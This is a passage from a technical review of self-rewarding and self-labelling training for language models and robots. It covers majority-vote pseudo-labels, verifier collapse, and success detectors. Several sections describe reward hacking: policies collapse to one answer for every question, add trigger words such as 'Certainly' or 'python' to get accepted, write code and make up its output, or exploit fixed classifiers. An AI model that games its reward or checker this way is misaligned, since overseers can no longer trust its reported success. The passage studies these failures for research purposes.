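The weaker Llama 2 fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds of plain self-rewarding. It reached 59.35% when a separate reward model, helped by the correct answers, ranked its answers instead. Even with this help, Llama 3 fell from 83.09% to 82.12% in the second round, so some of the decline under self-rewarding may come from repeated preference training rather than wrong labels.

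CREAM compares the current model's ranking with that of the model from the round before. Let C be the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all the prompts. The loss is then

loss = C × loss if the best answer should win + (1 − C) × loss if the worst should win

This turns the hard label into a soft one. If C is 0.73, the model is trained to give the top-ranked answer a 73% chance of being better, and no higher.

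Under plain self-rewarding, the first two versions of the model agreed on only 39% of pairs, fewer than random rankings would. With CREAM, agreement was 73% after the first round and 92% after the second, but the accuracy of its rankings never exceeded about 70%. If the 92% and 70% figures applied to the same pairs, the current model would rank at least about 30% of them wrongly but disagree with the previous model on only 8%. Both versions would then make the same mistake on at least about 22% of pairs, and measuring agreement can't reveal those mistakes.

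Two ways of judging within the same model can also disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability-based score with verdicts the model wrote when asked to judge. Over three rounds, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs. If every pair had a clearly better answer, one method would be wrong in each disagreement, so their average accuracy could be no higher than about 75%.

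Zhou and colleagues train the policy only on pairs where both methods agree, and they add a loss that penalizes disagreement between the two. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, this raised the length-adjusted win rate by 14%. But because the added loss trains the methods to agree, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

### Agreement across rounds on a fixed set of answers

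Liang and colleagues also use agreement over time in ConsistRM, the reward model that combines its current vote with a memory of earlier labels. Without the memory, average accuracy dropped to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model's.

Liang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the training pairs. It rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 steps, so the model corrected more labels than it made wrong. They then used the human labels to remove the wrong pseudo-labels and trained again, but average accuracy barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. Only about 9.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong in the later stages, and these seem to have done little damage.

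This is good evidence that self-training can correct mistakes, but the conditions were favourable. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, an existing dataset, so no policy could learn to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrated. Liang and colleagues also used human labels to choose the data, leaving out pairs that the model judged correctly in all eight attempts. A changing policy would supply new answers with no history for the memory to average.

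### Why one judge improved and another collapsed

SAVE's gain was in a reward model's accuracy on fixed benchmarks (77.3%), while Soft-SVeRL's collapse was in a policy's success on tasks that a program can check (55.1%). SAVE's reward model could have improved on the benchmarks while becoming less accurate on the answers its policy had learned to give.

The methods also differ in ways that probably favour SAVE. Its reward model has separate weights and is first trained on real preferences, whereas Command R7B was too weak a verifier to improve the policy even when frozen. SAVE also labels answers relative to the anchor. If the reward model added two points to every score, the anchor would soon rise by the same amount, and the same answers would count as good. Raising all scores therefore gains nothing in SAVE, but it directly increases the reward in Soft-SVeRL.

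SAVE also changes its judge slowly. The main part of the reward model has a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the policy's, and a penalty limits the policy's drift. Dash and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the shared model and no drift penalty. Different models respond differently to the same rate, so this comparison is rough. No experiment varies these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

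Longer training might also have changed the result for SAVE. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes experiments in which a model's reward is its own certainty. In these experiments, a policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that updated with the policy lasted for 150. A larger comparison with longer runs tested several rewards that models derive from their own outputs, and all of them failed by roughly 1,000 steps.

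Neither May study reports how often the judge mislabelled the current policy's answers as training went on. Dash and colleagues infer the always-yes collapse from a rising reward and a falling IFEval score. Their training prompts came with requirements that a program could check, so they could have compared the verifier's verdicts with the program's every 50 steps or so and plotted the false positive rate. SAVE's prompts are open-ended, so people would have to label a sample of answers from the beginning and end of training to make the same measurement.

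Comparing a separate judge that retrains on its own labels with a frozen copy would also show how much harm wrong labels do without shared updates. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) comes close to this with image generators. The policy trains for five rounds of 2,000 steps. The verifier stays frozen during each round and retrains between rounds on the current policy's images, using its own labels. The researchers measured how well its scores matched an external panel's rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Each retraining restored some agreement, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

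The verifier didn't change while the policy was learning, so simultaneous updates to shared weights can't explain the decline. Wrong labels are a likely cause, but coverage shift could have contributed. Rescoring the first round's images with each later verifier would help separate these two causes.

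## Training runs scored by majority vote and checked against hidden answers

Maths problems with known answers let researchers count wrong labels at every step of training. The policy's own majority vote supplies the pseudo-labels, as in TTRL, and the researchers compare them with an answer key withheld from the model. There is usually no separately trained judge, but the votes change whenever the policy does, so the comparison shows whether training corrects early mistakes or entrenches them.

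Most rewards can be right even when the majority vote picks a wrong label. Suppose that ten attempts give one wrong answer twice, the right answer once and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer as the label, but seven of the ten rewards are still right because the seven other wrong answers correctly get 0. If training then increases the repeated answer to nine attempts out of ten and the tenth is right, every reward is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run that began with only 37% of labels correct but 92% of rewards correct. In another run, from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

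### Early gains, then one answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. At each step, the model generated 32 answers to each of 16 questions, and the majority answer to each question determined the rewards. The researchers tested the model on competition problems outside the training data.

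Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. Training by majority vote on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, or on 919 older competition problems, reached the same peak accuracy as training with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, voting reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved with the key. Accuracy under voting peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy with the key kept rising gradually. The MATH run also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

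As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Giving the same answer every time maximizes the majority-vote reward because every sampled answer matches the majority.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on 7,500 MATH problems with eight answers per question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a possible 2, which includes one point for correct formatting, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Over the last 50 steps, nearly every answer the model gave was 1. About 2.4% of the true answers are 1, so its final accuracy was what it would get by always answering 1.

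Random labelling errors would favour different answers on different questions and partly cancel out. Ye and colleagues explain why these errors don't cancel with a simplified model, in which the score of answer k to question x is

score = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here h(x) represents the question and the reasoning so far, while b_k is the same for every question. If 1 wins the vote on a few questions, the update raises b_1. That makes 1 more likely on all the other questions, so it wins more votes there too. Once all eight answers to a question agree, they get equal rewards, and the question no longer produces an update that could reverse the shift.

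A penalty for drift doesn't prevent this, because it increases with each token (a word or part of a word) whose probability changes. Changing a short final answer therefore adds a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. In one example, the model correctly calculates two numbers, −2/3 and −1, and their sum, −5/3, then gives 1 as its answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case in which correct reasoning ends in 0.

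As a remedy, Ye and colleagues let the vote set the reward but update the model only on its reasoning, not on the tokens of the final answer. Training then remained stable for ten passes through the data. It also remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but performance declined gradually at half and collapsed rapidly at three quarters. With Qwen2.5-7B, their full method, which also counts votes differently, averaged 43.25% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.42% for plain voting at its best checkpoint and 43.90% for training with the answer key.

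The remedy doesn't correct the votes, so reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns a reward. Collecting more votes doesn't help much either. In a version without the new way of counting, raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 64 changed the smaller model's average from 34.38% to 34.42%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a vote's errors into those due to chance in sampling and those that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce only the errors due to chance, as the earlier bound on majority votes implies.

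Even before any collapse, a model can also lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it already solved most of the time.

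### Removing the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on maths in three ways: with the answer key, with majority labels, and with majority labels after using the key to remove the wrong ones. With unfiltered majority labels, performance improved early and then declined rapidly. Removing the wrong labels stabilised training. In the unfiltered runs, label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, as expected if wrong labels cause the drop.

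Removing questions with wrong labels provides the best evidence that those labels are a cause of collapse, but it also removes many of the hardest questions. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes, even when they judged easiness by the size of the majority, without using the answer key. Easy questions also have fewer wrong labels, so this result doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong labels. A useful control would remove equally hard questions whose labels are correct.

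Wrong labels alone may not cause collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also collected the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. The wrong labels stayed in the data, but training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* describes a harsher test that replaced every true answer with one of the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 9.8 points lower than with true answers, but there was no collapse.

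A likely reason is that fixed wrong labels differ from question to question, so no single answer can match them all. When the votes change with the policy, any answer can become the label for every question if the model gives it often enough. These experiments suggest that collapse requires both wrong labels and votes that change with the policy. However, they used different models and datasets, and none varied both factors at once.

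Dataset size matters too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just 30 competition problems, the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stops once the votes are unanimous, before the model finds a single answer that works for every problem. If so, a wrong answer that wins unanimously would also persist.

### Choosing which answers to check

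Since checking every label would be expensive, Wang and colleagues looked for the questions where a true label helps most. The training algorithm turns the rewards for a group of answers into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages once with the vote and once with the key, then measure the distance between the two lists. In the earlier problem, ten attempts gave the wrong answer 12 five times, the right answer 15 three times and two other answers once each, so the distance is about 5.8. If none of the ten had been right, it would be about 3.2, because the key would give every answer a 0 and the model would learn nothing. A true label is therefore more valuable when the right answer is present but outvoted than when it is absent.

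When Wang and colleagues used a limited number of true labels on the questions with the greatest distance, training improved most. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random. This comparison used the full answer key to choose the questions, which in practice would defeat the purpose of labeling only some of them. Their practical method trains two small classifiers on the true labels collected so far. One predicts whether a vote is right, and the other estimates how much a true label would help if the vote is wrong. The method drops a question from training when its vote is doubtful and a true label is expected to help little. With true labels for 20% of questions, this method consistently did better than plain voting and came much closer to the results of training with the full key.

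### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan and colleagues, who named the self-confirming loop, use three measures to describe how self-assigned rewards go wrong:

- noise = average of |reward used − reward from the key|
- coupling = 1 − average of |reward used − reward from the policy's own votes|
- skew = false negatives / false positives − right answers / wrong answers

Suppose a batch contains the problem with 12 and 15, and another on which nine of ten attempts are right. The vote makes eight mistakes on the first problem and none on the second, so noise is 8/20, or 0.4. Coupling is 1, its maximum, because the rewards come entirely from the policy's own votes. Three of the 12 right answers are false negatives and five of the 8 wrong answers are false positives, so skew is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. Skew would be zero if mistakes were equally likely on right and wrong answers. A negative value means that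 the vote is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

Tan and colleagues separated the effects by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic. They started with correct rewards and added errors that changed one measure at a time. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. With noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Coupling strengthened learning towards the majority answer, which helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, noise grew during training and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

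Their remedy pools the votes of several policies, each of which updates on a different share of the questions to keep them diverse. The reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − α) × its share of the pooled votes + α × (1 if it won, otherwise 0)

where α is the group's confidence in the winner. The method also trains on fewer copies of the winning answer when the policies disagree, and it merges the policies into one model at the end. It beat the best self-rewarding method by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with true labels.

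Pooled votes keep any mistake that most of the models share, as the pooled labels did in the image experiments. If the votes still split 5–3–1–1 and α is 0.5, the wrong answer, 12, gets a reward of 0.75 and the right answer, 15, gets 0.15. Noise on that problem falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but training still favours 12.

### A verifier trained on the votes

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, add a verifier without adding any true labels. The same model both answers and verifies, as follows.

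1. It writes 32 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes a draft label.
2. It checks the reasoning in a sample of the answers that agree with the label. The question stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are "correct".
3. It trains to call the majority answer correct and the least common answer incorrect, using equal numbers of each.
4. When it calls an answer incorrect, it writes a revision, which earns a reward for matching the majority.

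The balance in step 3 discourages the collapse into constant approval that Dash and colleagues saw, because a verifier that approved everything would be marked wrong half the time. But the verifier never trains to reject a majority answer, because a question drops out when the verifier rejects its majority answer. It learns about mistakes only from the rare answers. If the majority answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, the next update reinforces both errors. The method can therefore catch a shared mistake only if the faulty reasoning resembles something the verifier has learned to reject elsewhere.

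The verifier does seem to catch many of the wrong labels. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, labels from plain voting stayed about 70% accurate, while reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%. With the verifier, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. To get from 70% to 88% by filtering alone, the verifier would have to remove at least two thirds of the wrong labels. It could have removed a smaller share, because the policy's own votes may also have improved. The remaining 12% of labels are wrong but pass both the vote and the verifier.

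Pan and colleagues also measured how often the verifier judged answers correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose from 57.0% to 77.2% on MATH500 but fell from 56.9% to 55.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The policies also improved. Qwen2.5-7B's first answers averaged 43.8% over four benchmarks, compared with 41.1% under plain voting, and revising them raised the average to 45.8%.

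### Random and systematic verifier errors

Rad and colleagues showed that a policy can still learn the task from a noisy verifier if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They treated errors as random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the answer that the policy can learn to produce or avoid. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, using a program that made no checking errors except the ones they added on purpose.

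| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

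The policy could work around even extreme false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

False positives were more dangerous because the policy could learn to trigger them. The trigger "Certainly" could precede a correct calculation, but "python" led the model to write code and make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues predict a trigger's effect from how often it appears at the start of training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. A common trigger that goes with worse answers leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to disappear.

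The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the right one. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of accepted wrong answers but made the final result worse, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low. *Checking the Checkers* also concludes from 58 studies that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

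Majority voting is especially vulnerable to false positives, because a wrong answer only has to be the most common one to be marked correct. But accuracy also collapsed with the "python" checker, which never changed, so a collapse alone doesn't show confirmation bias. In the voting runs, the evidence for confirmation bias is that the labels became less accurate as training continued.

Using the exact checker once every ten steps mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger. Once every answer contained it, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward, so the policy could learn only from the exact checker.

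### How far the results extend

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train one with more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on that test by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from true rewards. Voting may therefore explain less of the early gains than it appears to. Prior exposure to the problems is much less likely to explain a fall to 2.4%.

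Larger models may fail less severely. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with majority votes, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, slightly below its starting point. Evidence from outside mathematics is limited, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also got worse on science questions, after a sharp jump in its reward. Of the paper's combinations of model and subject, only a maths-specialised model trained on maths remained stable under majority voting. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and two recordings of a robot placing a cube almost never match exactly.

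## Robots and computer-use agents that label their own attempts

Majority voting requires answers that can match, which robot attempts don't provide, so robots need another easy source of labels. One option is to label a recording by its source rather than its content. In VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2018, the user's photographs of the finished task count as successes and every state the robot visits counts as a failure. Labeling by source tends to reject real successes. Other systems use a judge to pick out the robot's successes and train the robot to imitate them, but this tends to keep false successes.

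### Labelling every attempt a failure

VICE retrains its classifier after each iteration, so a state that fools it soon becomes a negative example. To see how much this changes the classifier's verdicts, suppose that half of each training batch comes from the user's photographs and half from the robot. With the usual loss, the best prediction that a plain classifier can make for an image is

probability of success = e / (e + q)

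where e is how often such images appear among the photographs and q is how often they appear among the robot's. A cube hovering inside the tray never appears in the photographs, so e is zero and the prediction should fall to zero, however high it was at first. The more often the robot hovers, the more negative examples it supplies. A pseudo-label would have the opposite effect, because it would copy the classifier's mistake.

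As the robot improves, it produces successful images more often, and the best prediction for those images falls even though they are as good as before. Suppose that half of the photographs show the cube in the middle of the tray. When only 1% of the robot's images show it there, the best prediction for those images is 0.5/0.51, or 98%. When half of them do, the prediction falls to 50%. If half of the robot's images instead show the cube in a corner that appears in 5% of the photographs, the prediction is 0.05/0.55, or 9%.

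VICE has a partial answer to this. Its classifier includes the probability π that the policy assigns to its own action:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

The reward comes from f rather than D, and Singh and colleagues cite a proof that f converges to the logarithm of the success probability, so a success can in principle keep its reward even when it is common. But a network can overfit to the limited set of photographs, and Singh and colleagues say that preventing this sometimes takes several thousand examples.

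### What the wrong labels cost

Żołna and colleagues measured the damage directly, though in a small grid world rather than on a robot. Their agent receives instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Its reward is the output of a classifier trained to tell the agent's episodes from an expert's demonstrations. As in VICE, all of the agent's episodes count as negative examples.

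The researchers then used the environment's true reward to remove the agent's successful episodes from the negative examples. The agent never received that reward, so the two versions differed only in the classifier's training data. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The full sets contain 125,000 to 354,000 demonstrations, and the small sets are 1/64 as large.

| Task | Small set: all attempts are failures | Small set: successes removed | Full set: all attempts are failures | Full set: successes removed |
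|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

The wrong labels did far more harm when there were few demonstrations. A likely reason is that once the agent's successes look like the expert's, the classifier has to rely on quirks of the demonstrations to tell them apart, and it can memorise the quirks of 2,000 demonstrations more easily than those of 125,000.

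Removing the successes requires outside labels, so Żołna and colleagues also looked for a method that would work without them and stay accurate as the agent improved. They paired each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen instruction and labeled the pair a failure. That label is nearly always right, even if the agent is perfect, because an agent that has gone to the yellow key has almost certainly failed to pick up a box. On the small sets, this raised success to between 89.5% and 91.4%. Adding a second classifier, which learned to tell complete demonstrations from ones cut short, raised it to between 96.5% and 98.9%. On the hardest task, that was well above the 66.7% achieved by removing successes.

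A variant of this method shows why the classifier's training data has to include the agent's own behaviour. In the variant, the negative examples were expert demonstrations paired with the wrong instructions, so the classifier never trained on anything the agent had done. With the full set of demonstrations for the hardest task, the agent succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% when the classifier was trained to treat all the agent's attempts as failures. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited the variant's classifier.

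Swapping instructions requires more than one instruction, so a robot with a single task would first need a wider set of tasks that includes it. Żołna and colleagues tried this with the instruction to go to a red ball. An agent trained on instructions for many objects reached the ball 98.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for one that trained on that instruction alone and had all its attempts labelled failures. Both used a small number of demonstrations.

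### Adding a few human answers

Singh and colleagues combined VICE with their method of regularly asking the user whether the highest-scoring image shows a success. If the user says it does, they add the image to the original photographs. If the user says it doesn't, nothing changes, because VICE already treats the image as a failure.

The questions were designed to find false positives, but in this combination an answer can affect training only by confirming a success. The questions can also recover some successes that the classifier has started to reject, because the robot shows the user the highest-scoring image from each interval. A success rated at 20% is still shown if nothing else in its interval scored higher, but a success that scores below a failure in the same interval is not.

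A few confirmed images can make a large difference because there are so few starting photographs, and Singh and colleagues began each real task with 80. Suppose a tenth of the robot's images show a mug on its coaster at an angle that none of the photographs include. For a plain classifier trained on batches of half positives and half negatives, the best prediction for these images is zero. One confirmed image makes up 1/81 of the positives and raises the prediction to 11%. Ten confirmed images raise it to 53%, even though the same images remain among the negatives.

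The negative examples also came from all of the robot's stored attempts, not just its latest ones, which slows the reversal. If a robot's success rate rose steadily from zero to 100%, by the end every recent attempt would be mislabeled, but only about half of the stored attempts would be.

The experiment tested four methods on a real robot arm, with ten trials of each final policy. The fixed classifier in the last column was trained once, before the robot started to practise.

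| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE with questions | Questions alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled less than half a percent of the robot's recorded steps on each task. Because a "no" had no effect on the combined method, the gap between 0% and 100% on the mug task must come from at most 25 extra positive images or from chance differences between runs. That fits the idea that VICE alone was rejecting real successes. But the extra images may have helped simply because there were more positive examples. Giving VICE 105 photographs from the start would have tested this. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success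 rate as low as about 74%.

Simulated versions of three tasks, with five runs per method, gave similar results. With the combined method, the robot opened a cabinet door almost every time, while VICE alone and questions alone each failed in some runs. Singh and colleagues also used mixup, the blending of training examples that reduced confirmation bias in image classifiers. They used it here to make the reward change more smoothly as the robot approached the goal. Mixup helped greatly with opening the door and picking up a ball, but made pushing slightly worse.

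All these figures are success rates for the robot. They don't measure how many of the classifier's labels were wrong at each stage, so they can't show whether a particular mistake lasted or disappeared.

### Classifiers that stay fixed

A fixed classifier failed on all three of Singh and colleagues' real tasks, but later systems have used one successfully. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package for robot learning that includes VICE, but its experiments didn't use VICE. The reward for inserting a component into a circuit board came from the known position of the robot's hand, while the rewards for routing a cable and moving an object between bins came from an ordinary success classifier. The learned policies succeeded in all 100 trials of every task.

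*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) also trains the classifier first. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's success probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Final success rates on four insertion tasks were between 98% and 100%. One task was to seat a memory module in a computer, where half-inserted modules are common and the classifier could easily mistake one for a success.

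Both systems have help that Singh and colleagues' robot lacked. They start from 20 human demonstrations per task, and in PAKT an operator also takes over when the robot goes wrong. This help probably keeps the robot close to behaviour that the classifier judges reliably. A robot can still exploit a fixed classifier, but the classifier never trains on the results, so its good performance here is not evidence of how it would perform if retrained on its own labels.

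### False successes as training data

When a robot learns by imitating the attempts that its success detector labels as successes, false positives do more harm than false negatives. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector unusually clearly. Its robot learns five tasks in two rounds, including stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle.

1. The robot makes 50 real attempts at each task, and each attempt receives a success or failure label when the robot is reset.
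2. A video model trains on the recordings, so that it can predict what the cameras would show if the robot took a given action.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each task inside the video model.
4. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges whether each imagined attempt succeeded.
5. The policy trains on the real successes and on the imagined attempts that the judge accepted.

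The judge trains only once, on the labelled real attempts from the first round. At first it output only yes or no, and it accepted too many failures. Guo and colleagues therefore switched to a confidence filter, which accepts an attempt only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. They labelled 40 attempts by hand to compare the two rules.

| | Direct answer | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
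| Real successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Failures among accepted attempts | 35% | 17% |

The filter removes six false positives but adds five false negatives, so the number of correct verdicts rises only from 25 to 26. It is still useful for imitation, because the policy would have far fewer bad examples to copy. If 500 imagined attempts had the same mix, the direct answer would pass about 288, including 100 failures, while the filter would pass 150, including 25 failures. The filter would therefore discard about 63 successes to remove 75 failures.

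A false negative does less harm here than in VICE. The policy isn't trained on rejected attempts, so a rejected success is lost data, whereas VICE would train the classifier to label it a failure. The lost successes may not be random, though. The filter removes those the judge is least able to recognise, and if they involve unusual angles or unusual ways of doing the task, the policy's range of behaviour narrows.

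The sample is too small to estimate error rates precisely. Two false positives among 18 failures are compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 1% and 35%.

The imagined videos are a second source of false successes. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the video model and checked 50 clips in which the robot touched an object. When the model had trained only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of the 20 clips where the real robot had failed, and even a perfect judge would have accepted those. After the model also trained on the robot's own attempts, it showed false success in 1 of the 20 failures, but false failure in 4 of the 30 successes, up from 2. The retraining helped because the training target was real footage rather than the model's earlier predictions.

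The policy's average success rate in the real world rose from 46% to 74% after one round and 87% after two. Imitating only the real successes gave 65% and 75%, so the imagined data was useful even though some of its labels were probably wrong. No run used the judge's direct answers, so the filter's effect on the robot is unknown. The hand-labelled sample gives only a single estimate of the judge's accuracy, which can't show whether the judge missed more failures once the policy had changed.

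### How many flagged successes are real?

Sometimes the success detector is just a script that reads the robot's joints at the end of an episode. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* examines the failures such a script misses in two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. The study varied the object's position and friction to cause natural-looking failures, then kept 500 episodes per task that the script had marked as successes. According to the simulator, 47.6% of these episodes had actually failed in the task of passing a cube from one hand to the other, and 31.8% in the task of inserting a peg.

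Those percentages depend on how much the study disturbed the objects, so they aren't estimates of how often a working robot mislabels its data. How many false successes a second detector could find afterwards is a more general question. The study trained one such detector on joint speeds and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. Both learned from simulator labels and then stayed fixed.

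| Detector | Cube: false successes found | Peg: false successes found | Peg: real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speeds | 97.2% | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Camera image | 98.6% | 93.8% | 99.0% |

If these rates held for all 500 flagged peg episodes, the camera detector would reduce the share of failures from 31.8% to about 3%, and the joint detector would reduce it to about 17%.

Even the joint detector's figures probably overstate how well it would work on a real robot. Most failures in the cube task changed the load on the arm, which affected its movement. The differences in joint speed were only about one part in a thousand, but the simulator had no sensor noise. On a real robot, ordinary noise would hide a difference that small. A detector that relies on joint data may therefore keep labeling some failures as successes because it can't detect them. Adding a camera would help it detect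 these failures, while adding more labels wouldn't help much.

### Detectors trained on robot failures

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that success detectors trained on more robot failures did worse. It tested 13 detectors on whether they could judge the success of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people had staged or edited the rest.

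The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. A detector that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.50. The measure is closely related to J, the number that Rad and colleagues use to predict the direction of learning:

balanced accuracy = (1 + J) / 2

The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 (J = 0.54). Five of the six general-purpose models scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The five detectors built for robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and each did worse than the base model it was built on.

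Two of the specialists labeled almost every recording a failure. One of them was right on every attempt in a source that contained only failures, but scored close to 0.50 everywhere else. Another specialist, Guardian, scored 0.85 on edited failures from its own developers' benchmark, higher than any other detector, but only 0.50 on naturally occurring failures from a bin-picking robot. Gemini scored 0.79 and 0.89 on the same two sources.

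This is evidence of a coverage problem, not confirmation bias, because the specialists didn't train on their own verdicts. Most earlier collections come from a single project, with one set of robots, cameras and ways of producing failures, and a detector can learn to recognise those instead of failure in general. A judge that retrains on one robot's recent attempts has even narrower data. This may do less harm, since the judge only has to assess that robot, but it will matter when the policy starts failing in a new way.

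A detector's accuracy depends more on what it has to see than on the type of robot. Detectors did well when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and poorly when they had to judge whether two parts had made contact. On precise assembly tasks, the best score was 0.60 and the average was 0.52, which corresponds to a J of only 0.04. One specialist scored below 0.50 on seven sources, though some of those results could be due to chance. If J really is below zero, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a policy trained on the detector's verdicts will fail more often over time.

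Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of one strong model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. Longer reasoning didn't eliminate this tendency. If other judges share it, self-labelling would be risky. The evidence in a near-miss is unclear, and in the near-miss example, retraining entrenched the judge's mistakes if it began by accepting more than half of the near-misses.

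Combining detectors helped only slightly. They mostly made different mistakes, but a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in that comparison. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome helped about as much. A model chose the area from four frames and the instruction, without knowing the result, and Gemini then judged the enlarged view. Gemini's average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with 223 wrong verdicts corrected and 160 correct ones made wrong.

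### Agents that operate computers and phones

Computer-use agents work from screenshots and act by clicking, swiping and typing. Their judges have one advantage over a robot's, because the screen often displays the result in words. But a task can take dozens of steps, and the recording may not include the screen that shows whether it succeeded.

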